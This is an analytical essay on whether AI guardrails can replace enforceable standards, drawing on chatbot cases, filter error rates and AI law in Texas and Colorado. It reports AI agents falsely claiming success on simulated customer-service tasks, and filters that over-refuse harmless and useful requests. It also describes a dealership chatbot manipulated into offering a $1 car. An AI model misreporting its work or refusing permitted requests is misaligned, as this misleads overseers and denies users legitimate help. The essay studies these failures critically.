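# Whether AI guardrails can substitute for enforceable standards, or only bridge the time until standards exist

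## What guardrails and enforceable standards are, and what the bridge argument claims

An AI guardrail is a limit that a company sets on its own artificial intelligence, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a public promise not to build certain products. An enforceable standard is a requirement that somebody outside the company can check and punish. Guardrails are common. Enforceable standards written for AI are still scarce in much of the world: *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of its twenty jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own. (France and Germany fall in that half only because EU law applies there directly.)

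One common response to that gap is the bridge argument, which is that guardrails cannot replace enforceable standards but make it responsible to adopt AI until standards exist. Some writers think this is too modest, because voluntary governance could replace enforceable standards permanently. Others suspect that guardrails are partly why the law is late.

### Three things people call guardrails

People use the word "guardrail" loosely. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer for IBM, applies it to policies, technical controls and monitoring. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) notes that politicians also use it for laws, as when Senator Chuck Schumer called for "government-imposed guardrails". If laws count as guardrails, it makes no sense to ask whether guardrails can replace law, so the narrower meaning of limits that companies set for themselves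 is more useful here. This narrower meaning still covers three rather different things.

A runtime filter is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks or changes it. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot which fund to buy. The model drafts an answer, a second program classifies it as investment advice, and the customer sees a referral to a human adviser instead. CMOtech UK's *AI guardrails* (2025) describes such a filter for a European financial firm with American customers. This approach is limited because somebody has to define the forbidden categories in advance. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, points out that misleading advice can look normal, pass through a filter, and still leave the company liable.

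An internal control is a procedure inside the company, such as testing, monitoring or sign-off before release. A retailer might keep a chatbot offline until a named manager has read the test conversations and approved them. On a much larger scale, the AI developer Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers in 2026 instead of releasing it generally, because of what hackers could do with it. A commentary in Just Security welcomed the choice but described it as alarming that a government had to depend on a company's goodwill for it.

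A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. For instance, a company might promise to label every image its AI produces. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Nobody outside the company could force it to keep the promise.

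It helps to distinguish between filters, internal sign-offs and public commitments, because outsiders can see much more of some than of others. When a filter fails, a customer may well have a screenshot. When a manager skips a sign-off, probably only colleagues know. A company's public commitments are easy to read, but outsiders often can't tell whether the company keeps them.

### What makes a standard enforceable

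An enforceable standard has five parts: a requirement, someone who must meet it, a way to check compliance, an enforcer, and a penalty for a breach. A case that Wildeford describes has all five. In 2024 a political consultant used an AI clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, fined the consultant $6 million. The service provider that transmitted the calls was required to verify caller IDs, and the commission could investigate whether it had. The commission fined the provider $1 million for failing to do so properly. The caller ID rule was not written with AI in mind, so existing law can cover some uses of AI even without a law specific to AI.

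Calling a document a standard does not make it enforceable. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, cites a database of almost 300 published AI standards, from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and says it is hard to tell how far the industry follows them. Mandatory wording does not make a document enforceable either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counted 94 requirements with the word "must", and most of them were outside binding law. Lawyers call such requirements soft law, which Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines as measures that are not directly enforceable but can still create real obligations. Soft law includes guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards.

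Enforceable standards also do not have to be rigid. Coglianese and Crum contrast fixed rules, such as a ban on facial recognition, with management-based regulation, which requires a firm to manage its own risks under constant human oversight. They prefer management-based rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to know the right fixed rule. They give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models, under which a model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes and developers might be unable to find the problem.

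Management-based regulation matters for the bridge argument because it can turn a procedure that a company already follows into a legal duty. The tests and the sign-off may stay the same, but an outsider can now demand to see them and penalise the company for skipping them.

### The bridge argument

A feature in issue 49 of Intelligent CXO, a magazine for executives, argues that guardrails cannot replace enforced standards but serve as "a vital bridge to responsible AI adoption". Its author, Dorian Selz, is co-founder and chief executive of Squirro, a Swiss-based company that sells AI software, including guardrails, to businesses. Squirro's *Safeguard AI With AI Guardrails for Trusted Enterprise Solutions* advertises a 35% reduction in compliance risks without explaining how the company measured it. Squirro has also invested in a firm that makes guardrail-management systems. Squirro's commercial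 interest in guardrails is a reason to want independent evidence that they work, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Selz's reasons are that policymakers are still struggling to align AI rules across countries, that companies "can't afford to wait", and that guardrails build trust and give a company an edge over slower rivals. Written out in full, the argument needs rather more than that:

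1. Guardrails cannot do everything that enforceable standards do, so AI needs enforceable standards eventually.
2. Lawmakers are slow, and those standards are not here yet.
3. Companies will adopt AI in the meantime, because waiting costs them too much.
4. Good guardrails cut the risks of early adoption far enough to make it responsible.
5. Enforceable standards do come in the end, and guardrails do not hold them up.

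Therefore companies should install guardrails and go ahead, and everybody else can accept this because it is temporary.

Few people dispute that law is slow or that companies are adopting AI anyway. It is less clear what "responsible" means. Selz lists four kinds of guardrail. Governance guardrails keep the system within law, ethics and company policy; role-based ones fit its actions to each user's rights; performance ones maintain efficiency and quality; and "brandkey" ones keep the text on brand. The last two mainly serve the company. If "responsible" means only that the AI does what its owner wants, the claim is easy to satisfy and of little interest to a customer or a bystander. For the argument to matter to them, guardrails have to reduce harm to people outside the company, and somebody other than the vendor has to be able to check that they do.

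The bridge argument depends on standards eventually arriving, and this claim gets even less support. Selz urges policymakers to cooperate but doesn't explain how a company's guardrails lead to law. A 2024 commentary in Fortune says that responsibility for a common set of AI guardrails ultimately lies with government, "but we're not there", and it doesn't explain how to get there either.

Enforcement sometimes comes before internal controls, the reverse of the order the bridge argument assumes. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) call for both legislation and company self-monitoring, and cite finance as the model. By their account, regulators fined many brokers and banks in the 1990s for failing their clients, new laws followed over the next decades, and financial firms created compliance departments. In that case, the internal controls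 were largely a response to enforcement.

### How voluntary practice becomes law

Gupta and a more recent writer, Mingyan Liu, explain part of how voluntary guardrails could turn into enforceable standards. Gupta, a technology lawyer who had earlier advised India's IT ministry, starts with social media, where platforms set up complaint systems for users before most countries required them. Other companies copied the practice, and legislators followed. India made a grievance mechanism mandatory in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to handle complaints internally. Gupta saw the same pattern beginning in AI. Developers had popularised model cards, which are something like nutrition labels for AI models, and the EU's AI Act mentions them in its preamble. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave)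 and the labelling of AI-made content.

Voluntary practice can give lawmakers a draft, but it is unreliable until they use it because each company decides what the practice means. Meta disclosed the pre-training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested AI image generators and found that several, including ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney, produced fake election images despite policies against election misinformation. Midjourney performed worst, and within days it was blocking fake images of Biden and Trump. Outside testing and embarrassment got this result without any law, but only after the failure and at the company's discretion. Gupta concludes that industry practice is useful raw material but that consistency needs the force of law.

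The American half of Gupta's example no longer holds, because the Trump administration has since rescinded its predecessor's executive orders on AI oversight. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026), a policy intern at the Federation of American Scientists, compares two cases to ask why some soft law becomes hard law and some disappears.

The successful example is the Cybersecurity Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised federal agencies' yearly security audits around the framework's five functions. No new law or order required this, and the agencies already had the officials and auditors to do the work. A year later an executive order and a budget-office memo gave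 agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework. An agency that did badly risked its IT budget. Government contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies with security programmes aligned with the framework a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was a voluntary code that failed to become law. The Obama administration published it in 2012 and said it wanted Congress to enact it. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforce it. Industry said the draft would block innovation, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

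Liu draws three conditions from the comparison. Existing offices and audits must be able to support the new rule. The government must have some leverage, such as control over budgets or contracts, over the organisations it wants to bind. And somebody has to plan the transition, including what triggers it, because it "doesn't happen naturally". Wanting a law was not enough in 2012, since the government did not fund Google's IT budget and was not Facebook's customer. Liu thinks AI is more promising because AI companies want federal contracts. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models, which Liu treats as a first step that still needs a transition plan.

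The framework's success is narrower than the word "skyscraper" suggests. An executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies, but a later president could revoke that order. As Liu says, the framework is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure, and the state laws reward companies that follow it without penalising those that don't. Binding private companies across the whole economy is harder, and the privacy code failed to do it.

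### Two rival views

People who think voluntary governance can suffice usually start from the laws we are likely to get rather than ideal ones. Pearl lists six obstacles to effective AI regulation in the United States: technology that outpaces legislation, policymakers' lack of expertise, industry capture of regulators, political gridlock, outdated institutions, and the complexity of AI itself. Soft law can move faster and apply across borders. Technology Liberation Front's *AI governance on the ground vs on the books* (2022) describes it as a complement to formal rules and "sometimes even a substitute". Wildeford, who ultimately favors binding rules, adds that early regulation can backfire and that voluntary practice has more legal force than it seems to. Courts in negligence cases look at what comparable companies do, so once a safety practice is common, a company that skips it may have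 trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

The more developed versions back promises with enforcement. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, expects industry bodies to become a primary mechanism of American AI governance in the near term. The strongest would write enforceable rulebooks, run audits, and punish violators by limiting their membership, certification and access to markets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government license private certifiers. Developers who opted in would gain legal protections that the certifier could revoke. Mueller and Yoo (2025) also defend private standards but grant that they are "not a cure-all".

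These proposals get more convincing as they get more like law. According to Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. If it had these features, along with audits and penalties, it would be issuing enforceable standards in the five-part sense, although industry would write them. Without these features, voluntary governance produces what *Beyond Training* (2026) calls "a floor that binds only the signatories". Competition also lowers that floor, because each developer gains by being a little less careful than the rest, even though all of them may be better off if everyone is careful.

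The opposite view is that guardrails delay law. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that ethics codes and advisory boards with no power to change a product become "guardrail theater". They argue that these measures also reduce the pressure for binding rules, because a company under criticism can point to its principles and lawmakers can feel that enough is happening. Researchers call this crowding out. Hartzog and colleagues still consider some soft measures, such as bias mitigation, worth having underneath substantive rules, but they regard self-imposed standards as ineffective unless external legal constraints and sanctions accompany them.

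The two camps largely agree on how self-regulation reduces the pressure for external regulation. City Journal quotes Gavoor as writing that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes", and that companies regulate themselves partly for that reason. Gavoor sees this as an incentive to regulate well, while Hartzog and colleagues see it as the problem. They disagree about whether the self-regulation that relieves the pressure works.

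The evidence that AI principles delay law is weaker than proponents' confidence suggests. Hartzog and colleagues can show that there are many AI principles and very little law, but the gridlock Pearl describes would leave just as little law if there were no principles at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows US state bills on advanced AI up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills stalled and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. This evidence is also ambiguous, because industry practice may have given legislators something they could pass, or it may have limited what they asked for.

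Even if everyone acts in good faith, voluntary practice in AI may not have time to mature into law. Aviation is the favourite example of that transition, but Wildeford points out that it had decades to make it. An industry also has to survive its accidents in order to learn from them.

### Four questions for any guardrail

General arguments don't settle much of this, so it makes sense to look at particular guardrails and ask the same four questions about each.

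A guardrail should be judged by whether it changed what the AI or the company did, for example by blocking an output or postponing a release, and publishing a policy is not enough.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI laboratories write their own commitments, define the risks, and choose the criteria for judging the results. A guardrail is worth more if outsiders such as auditors, regulators or journalists can test it than if only its owner can.

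What did a breach cost? Fines are the obvious case, but lost contracts, lawsuits and public embarrassment count too, provided that they actually happened.

Binding rules may follow a guardrail without being influenced by it, so the order of events alone proves little. Better evidence of influence is a law that adopts the guardrail's content, or a legislator who cites a voluntary scheme as a reason to delay legislation.

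## A customer-service chatbot: what guardrails do for a company that adopts AI

In December 2023 people discovered that the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, would talk about almost anything. Chris White, a software engineer, asked it to write a computer script, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other people tried it, and one got the chatbot to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer," it replied. The offer wasn't binding, as Landymore recounts in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*. Fullpath, which supplies the chatbot to hundreds of dealerships, shut it down on the Watsonville site. Fullpath's chief executive argued that the chatbot had done well, because most of the pranksters failed and it gave away no confidential information. Tighter limits were apparently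 easy to add once the company had a reason, since Fullpath had already locked down most of the chatbot when The Autopian tried it for *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*, about a day after the first reports.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gives no bereavement fare after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. One employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the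 airline could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

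Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also cited terms in its tariff but never submitted them. It had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

No AI law was involved. The duty not to mislead customers carelessly is much older than chatbots, so for this kind of harm there wasn't really a legal gap for guardrails to bridge. But enforcement was weak. It took 15 months and depended on a customer who had kept a screenshot and was willing to fight an airline over a few hundred dollars. Most people would presumably have given up, and an award of that size gives a large airline little financial reason to test its chatbot.

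The two failures also call for different guardrails. Fullpath could have dealt with both the script and the Tahoe by confining its chatbot to questions about cars and barring it from agreeing to prices. Neither limit would have affected the incorrect bereavement answer, because it was polite and on topic.

### One question through a guarded system

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Researchers at NatWest, a British bank, have been more forthcoming about theirs. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe a chatbot that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. If an airline had a similar system, Moffatt's question would go through six steps:

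1. Software checks the question before the model answers it. NatWest's input filters block hateful or manipulative messages, requests for products outside the chatbot's job, questions about the bank's internal processes, and anything that is not in English. A question about funeral travel passes.
2. The system limits what the chatbot can look up according to who is asking. A logged-in passenger's chat can open that passenger's booking and nobody else's, while a member of staff might have wider access.
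3. The model drafts an answer, which in this case is that Moffatt can fly now and claim within 90 days.
4. Another program checks the draft. If it compares the draft with the airline's own bereavement page, it can catch the contradiction. If it only looks for insults and leaked data, the draft goes through.
5. The system hands some chats over to a person. NatWest's does this when customers want to end the conversation or show signs of vulnerability, and a recent death could reasonably count as one.
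6. The system logs what happened.

Step 4 is the one that matters for Moffatt, and it works only if someone at the airline thought to check the chatbot's answers against policy.

NatWest's guardrails did well in the bank's own tests, which were run partly on simulated customers. Atreya and colleagues report that the input filters detected hate speech and attempts to override the chatbot's instructions with over 98% accuracy, and that the output filters identified made-up content with over 95% accuracy. They also report that over 90% of hand-offs were warranted and that over 90% of the warranted hand-offs took place. The accuracy figures don't separate harmful messages that get through from harmless ones that the filter blocks, though these errors hurt different people.

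*Persona Guardrail* (2026) presents a guardrail system for AI agents that logs details of every interaction, including the decision, the rule applied, the policy version and the time taken. The system's routine metrics leave out the text of the messages, and engineers keep only limited samples of the text for a limited time. That protects customers' privacy, but a company might have no copy of a particular wrong answer. (Moffatt's case rested on his own screenshot.) *Persona Guardrail* also warns that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an estimate of its error rate. To find the error rate, somebody has to review a sample of messages and judge which ones the filter should have blocked.

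### How often filters err, and who bears the errors

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, which sounds like a good filter. The numbers work out as follows:

- Harmful messages stopped: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so 50 get through.
- Harmless messages blocked: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990.
- Share of blocked messages that were harmful: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%.

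So more than nine in ten of the messages that the filter blocks are harmless. This happens without any malfunction, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are harmful messages to catch.

The company can change this mix. A typical filter gives each message a risk score, and somebody chooses the cutoff at which it starts blocking. With a lower cutoff, fewer people are harmed by messages that get through, but the chatbot refuses to answer more ordinary customers. A higher cutoff has the opposite effect. Unless the filter improves, moving the cutoff only shifts errors from one group to the other.

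Measured error rates vary widely between filters. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous queries and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but let through more than half of the dangerous ones. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms on platforms with young users. On English text, it flagged 88.6% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones.

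The table applies these rates to the same million messages.

| Filter | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked or flagged | Harmful missed (of 1,000) | Harmless blocked or flagged (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Llama Guard | 98.6% | 7.4% | 14 | 73,926 |
| OpenAI moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 540 | 1,998 |
| Tuteliq Detect (English) | 88.6% | 1.3% | 114 | 12,987 |

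A company that switched from OpenAI's tool to Llama Guard at these rates would stop 526 more harmful messages and block 71,928 more harmless ones, or about 137 harmless messages for every extra harmful one stopped. Blocking that many may be reasonable to prevent a poisoning but not to prevent a rude joke.

The rates come from test sets, so a company's own traffic could look quite different. Tuzhykov's harmless cases deliberately resemble harmful ones, which probably exaggerates the false alarms on ordinary traffic. But the worked example's 1% isn't pessimistic either. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new filter on real harmless traffic, and on average they intercepted between 3.69% and 5.05% of text queries. On the million messages, that would be roughly 37,000 to 50,000 people with a legitimate question and no answer. (On traffic that included images the rate was at most 0.60%.)

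Blocking a message can also do more than inconvenience the user. Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of a model that already gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the dangerous medical queries. The filter cut that to 0.1%, but it also cut the model's score for safe and useful replies, such as advice to see a doctor, from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because people now got little more than a refusal.

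Tuzhykov's results on gambling harm show how much can depend on the cutoff. Tuteliq gave every harmful message in that category a higher risk score than any harmless one, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. A lower cutoff would have caught them all without flagging any harmless ones. Tuteliq also missed more than a third of the messages in which a bystander reported harm to someone else, although Tuzhykov did not use the settings that Tuteliq offers for such reports.

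Outsiders rarely see any of this. Tuteliq's published model card gives no false-positive rate for harmless text. Tuzhykov's study is more independent than the vendor's own tests, but Tuteliq had engaged the software company that commissioned and paid for it, and Tuteliq's responses to individual cases remain confidential. Most companies that run a chatbot publish even less. They normally set the cutoff without outside review, and the customers it affects have no say in it.

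### Harm that fits no category

Better cutoffs would not have helped Moffatt, because no plausible list of harmful content includes an airline's refund deadline. The IAPP article on the limits of guardrails argues that this is usual, because legal liability mostly comes from context. "Apply within 90 days" is good advice if the airline allows retroactive claims and a misrepresentation if it doesn't. Likewise, a chatbot can treat one group of customers worse than another without any single reply looking wrong. The article's authors work for Luminos.AI, which has a commercial interest in persuading companies that filters are not enough, but the evidence from elsewhere mostly supports their argument.

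Filters struggle with context even inside the categories they are supposed to cover. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an outside audit of the AutoMod tool on the streaming site Twitch, found that it caught only 22% of hateful messages. Almost 90% of those it missed contained no swearing, while nearly 73% of the harmless messages it blocked in one test set did. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a similar problem with legal questions. A filter not tuned for them wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (35.7%), apparently because they contained alarming words. One example is the question of whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime.

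The problem gets worse when a chatbot can take actions as well as answer questions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed 9,876 runs of AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. In 44–52% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, the agent reported success although it had not done the job. A filter would find nothing to flag in a message confirming a refund that never happened. AI models that reviewed the conversations were also poor at spotting these cases, because they treated the agent's confident tone as evidence. In the telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, false reports of success made up only 3% of failures.

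The IAPP paper goes a bit far if it means that software can't deal with context at all. An output check that compares answers with the company's own policies is still a filter, and it might well have caught the bereavement error. But someone has to write and update such checks for each business, and they cover only anticipated mistakes. The paper recommends testing the system on customers' ordinary questions, because attempts to break it reveal little about how it handles them. It also suggests that lawyers ask their technical colleagues which risks the filters leave out and what happens when a filter fails. Air Canada seems to have had no good answer to the second question beyond a note to update the chatbot.

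### Whether guardrails build trust and speed up adoption

Selz plausibly claims that guardrails build trust and give companies an edge over slower rivals. Companies can add a filter to a general-purpose model without retraining it and reuse the same filter elsewhere. A company that deploys a chatbot without adequate limits can end up dropping it, as the Watsonville dealer did after the prank.

There is some field evidence that guardrails speed up AI adoption, but not much. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*, from November 2026, summarises researchers' interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organisations. The researchers recommend shared platforms with built-in access limits, activity logs and escalation to people. They report that these platforms help business units launch AI applications faster, partly because the units can reuse what already exists. People who know where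 the limits are plausibly also spend less time negotiating them. But interviews with leaders can't establish how fast the same companies would have moved without the platforms, and some of the speed comes from reusing software, which isn't a guardrail.

NatWest's chatbot also did better than the phone menu it was meant to replace. The best version improved sorting accuracy by 30.6% in simulated cases, and the average improvement was 16% in tests by the bank's own experts. Atreya and colleagues don't report how the chatbot would have done without its guardrails, so the gain could come entirely from the underlying model.

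Neither study reports asking customers whether guardrails made them trust a company more. The satisfaction ratings at NatWest came from the bank's experts. Customers can't see most guardrails. They see whether the chatbot answers their question and whether the answer turns out to be true, and a strict filter can make the chatbot answer fewer questions without making its answers more accurate. So the claim that guardrails build trust applies at best to managers, who may be more willing to launch a chatbot that has them. That would speed up adoption whether or not the guardrails protect anybody outside the company.

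### How voluntary frameworks gain legal weight

Companies that want something more systematic than a filter often turn to two documents. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations on governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of their AI. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind behind modern chatbots. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It requires policies, defined responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews, and independent auditors can certify a company against it.

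Neither document sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot's filter. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process for choosing the filter's cutoff, but the cutoff may still be bad. Neither document is law, but they gain legal force when others attach consequences to them, usually in a contract or statute.

Contracts are the simpler route. A bank that buys a chatbot can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and can end the contract if the certificate lapses. Between those two companies, the requirement has all five parts of an enforceable standard, with the bank as the enforcer. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a vendor requirement in large companies' purchasing reviews, but Bright Defense sells compliance services, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The contract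 mainly protects the bank, because a customer who gets bad advice is not a party to it and usually can't enforce it.

A statute can instead offer companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework, as Ohio and Utah do for data breaches. Texas does something similar for AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company from liability under the Act if it discovers its own violation in certain ways. One of these is an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a safe harbour in its own right, but the wording of the Act fits a narrower reading, in which the company must also have found the violation through its internal review. On that reading the framework adds little, because a company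 that finds a violation through testing or user feedback has the same defence without following any framework.

The Act's prohibitions also limit the defence. Most of its bans on private companies require intent, for example to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A chatbot that carelessly misstates a refund policy doesn't violate these bans, so a company in Air Canada's position would not need the defence. A customer in Moffatt's position could not sue under the Act anyway, because only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties then range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

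The Act does let the attorney general ask about a company's filters, but only after a consumer complains through the attorney general's website. The complaint has to allege something that the Act forbids. The attorney general can then demand the measures that the company uses to judge its system's performance, the system's known limitations, and a general description of its safeguards. The company might then have to explain its error rates to somebody who can take it to court.

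Following NIST's framework doesn't protect a company from other laws, because the AI Act's defence covers only actions under that Act. In October 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI over harms that he attributes to ChatGPT, including encouragement of suicide. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* says the suit alleges breaches of consumer protection laws. Paxton has asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from its product and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). If he wins on that point, an outsider would have a say before release, which neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework requires. But enforcement by one elected official depends partly on that official's priorities, and the Tribune notes that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with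 OpenAI, is a major backer of Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

Colorado went further than Texas but later repealed and replaced its law. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they used AI for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company could demonstrate that care by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The Act also had a separate defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations, which, in the wording IRMI gives, names both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. This was much closer to what supporters of the bridge argument hope for, because voluntary practice would have counted directly towards meeting a legal duty.

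Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer, such as telling consumers when AI has influenced an important decision about them. If the question is whether a company gave that notice, the company has less need to prove that it was generally careful. That is a fair point, but companies that built NIST programmes for legal protection in Colorado no longer get it. The new duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The EU's harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance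 across a whole market, but an American state's defence applies only in that state and ends if the legislature repeals it.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, largely exempts customer-service chatbots. It does not cover a chatbot that gives information or answers questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people, and if an acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. The company can write that policy itself, so this guardrail has legal weight because it helps exempt the chatbot from the statute. If the chatbot misstates a refund policy, the customer is left with the same sort of claim that Moffatt brought.

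## Chemical makers and nuclear plants: what earlier self-regulation achieved

AI guardrails are too new for anyone to have measured their effects over a decade, but two older industries have longer records of self-regulation. American chemical makers and nuclear operators each set up a scheme to regulate themselves after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The chemical scheme seems to have done little to cut its members' pollution, while the nuclear one was, by several accounts, a success.

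### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

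The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed the kinds of action companies should take but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a level, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled anyone, partly because antitrust rules restrict how far competitors can punish each other.

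This still had a chance of working, because executives who have to discuss their results in front of other executives may be embarrassed into improving, and companies can learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply. It also risked failing, because a heavy polluter could join to look respectable, and any member could adopt the codes on paper without carrying them out.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested both predictions using the yearly reports of toxic emissions that individual plants have been legally required to send the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. The reports they used run from 1987 to 1996, covering three years before the programme and seven years of it. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned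 about a third of the plants. The rest of the industry served as the comparison group.

Comparing raw tonnage would have been unfair, because big plants emit more and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox dealt with this in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.
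2. For each narrow sector and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a dirtier plant than its peers got a positive score.
4. They averaged the plants' scores into a score for each company, giving more weight to plants with more production.

They then compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year, adjusting for size, sector, starting score and how well known the company was. (For the last of these they asked business students which companies and brands they recognised.)

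Members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The gap in improvement between members and non-members was 0.045 standard deviations a year, which is small compared with ordinary year-to-year variation of about 0.4 standard deviations.

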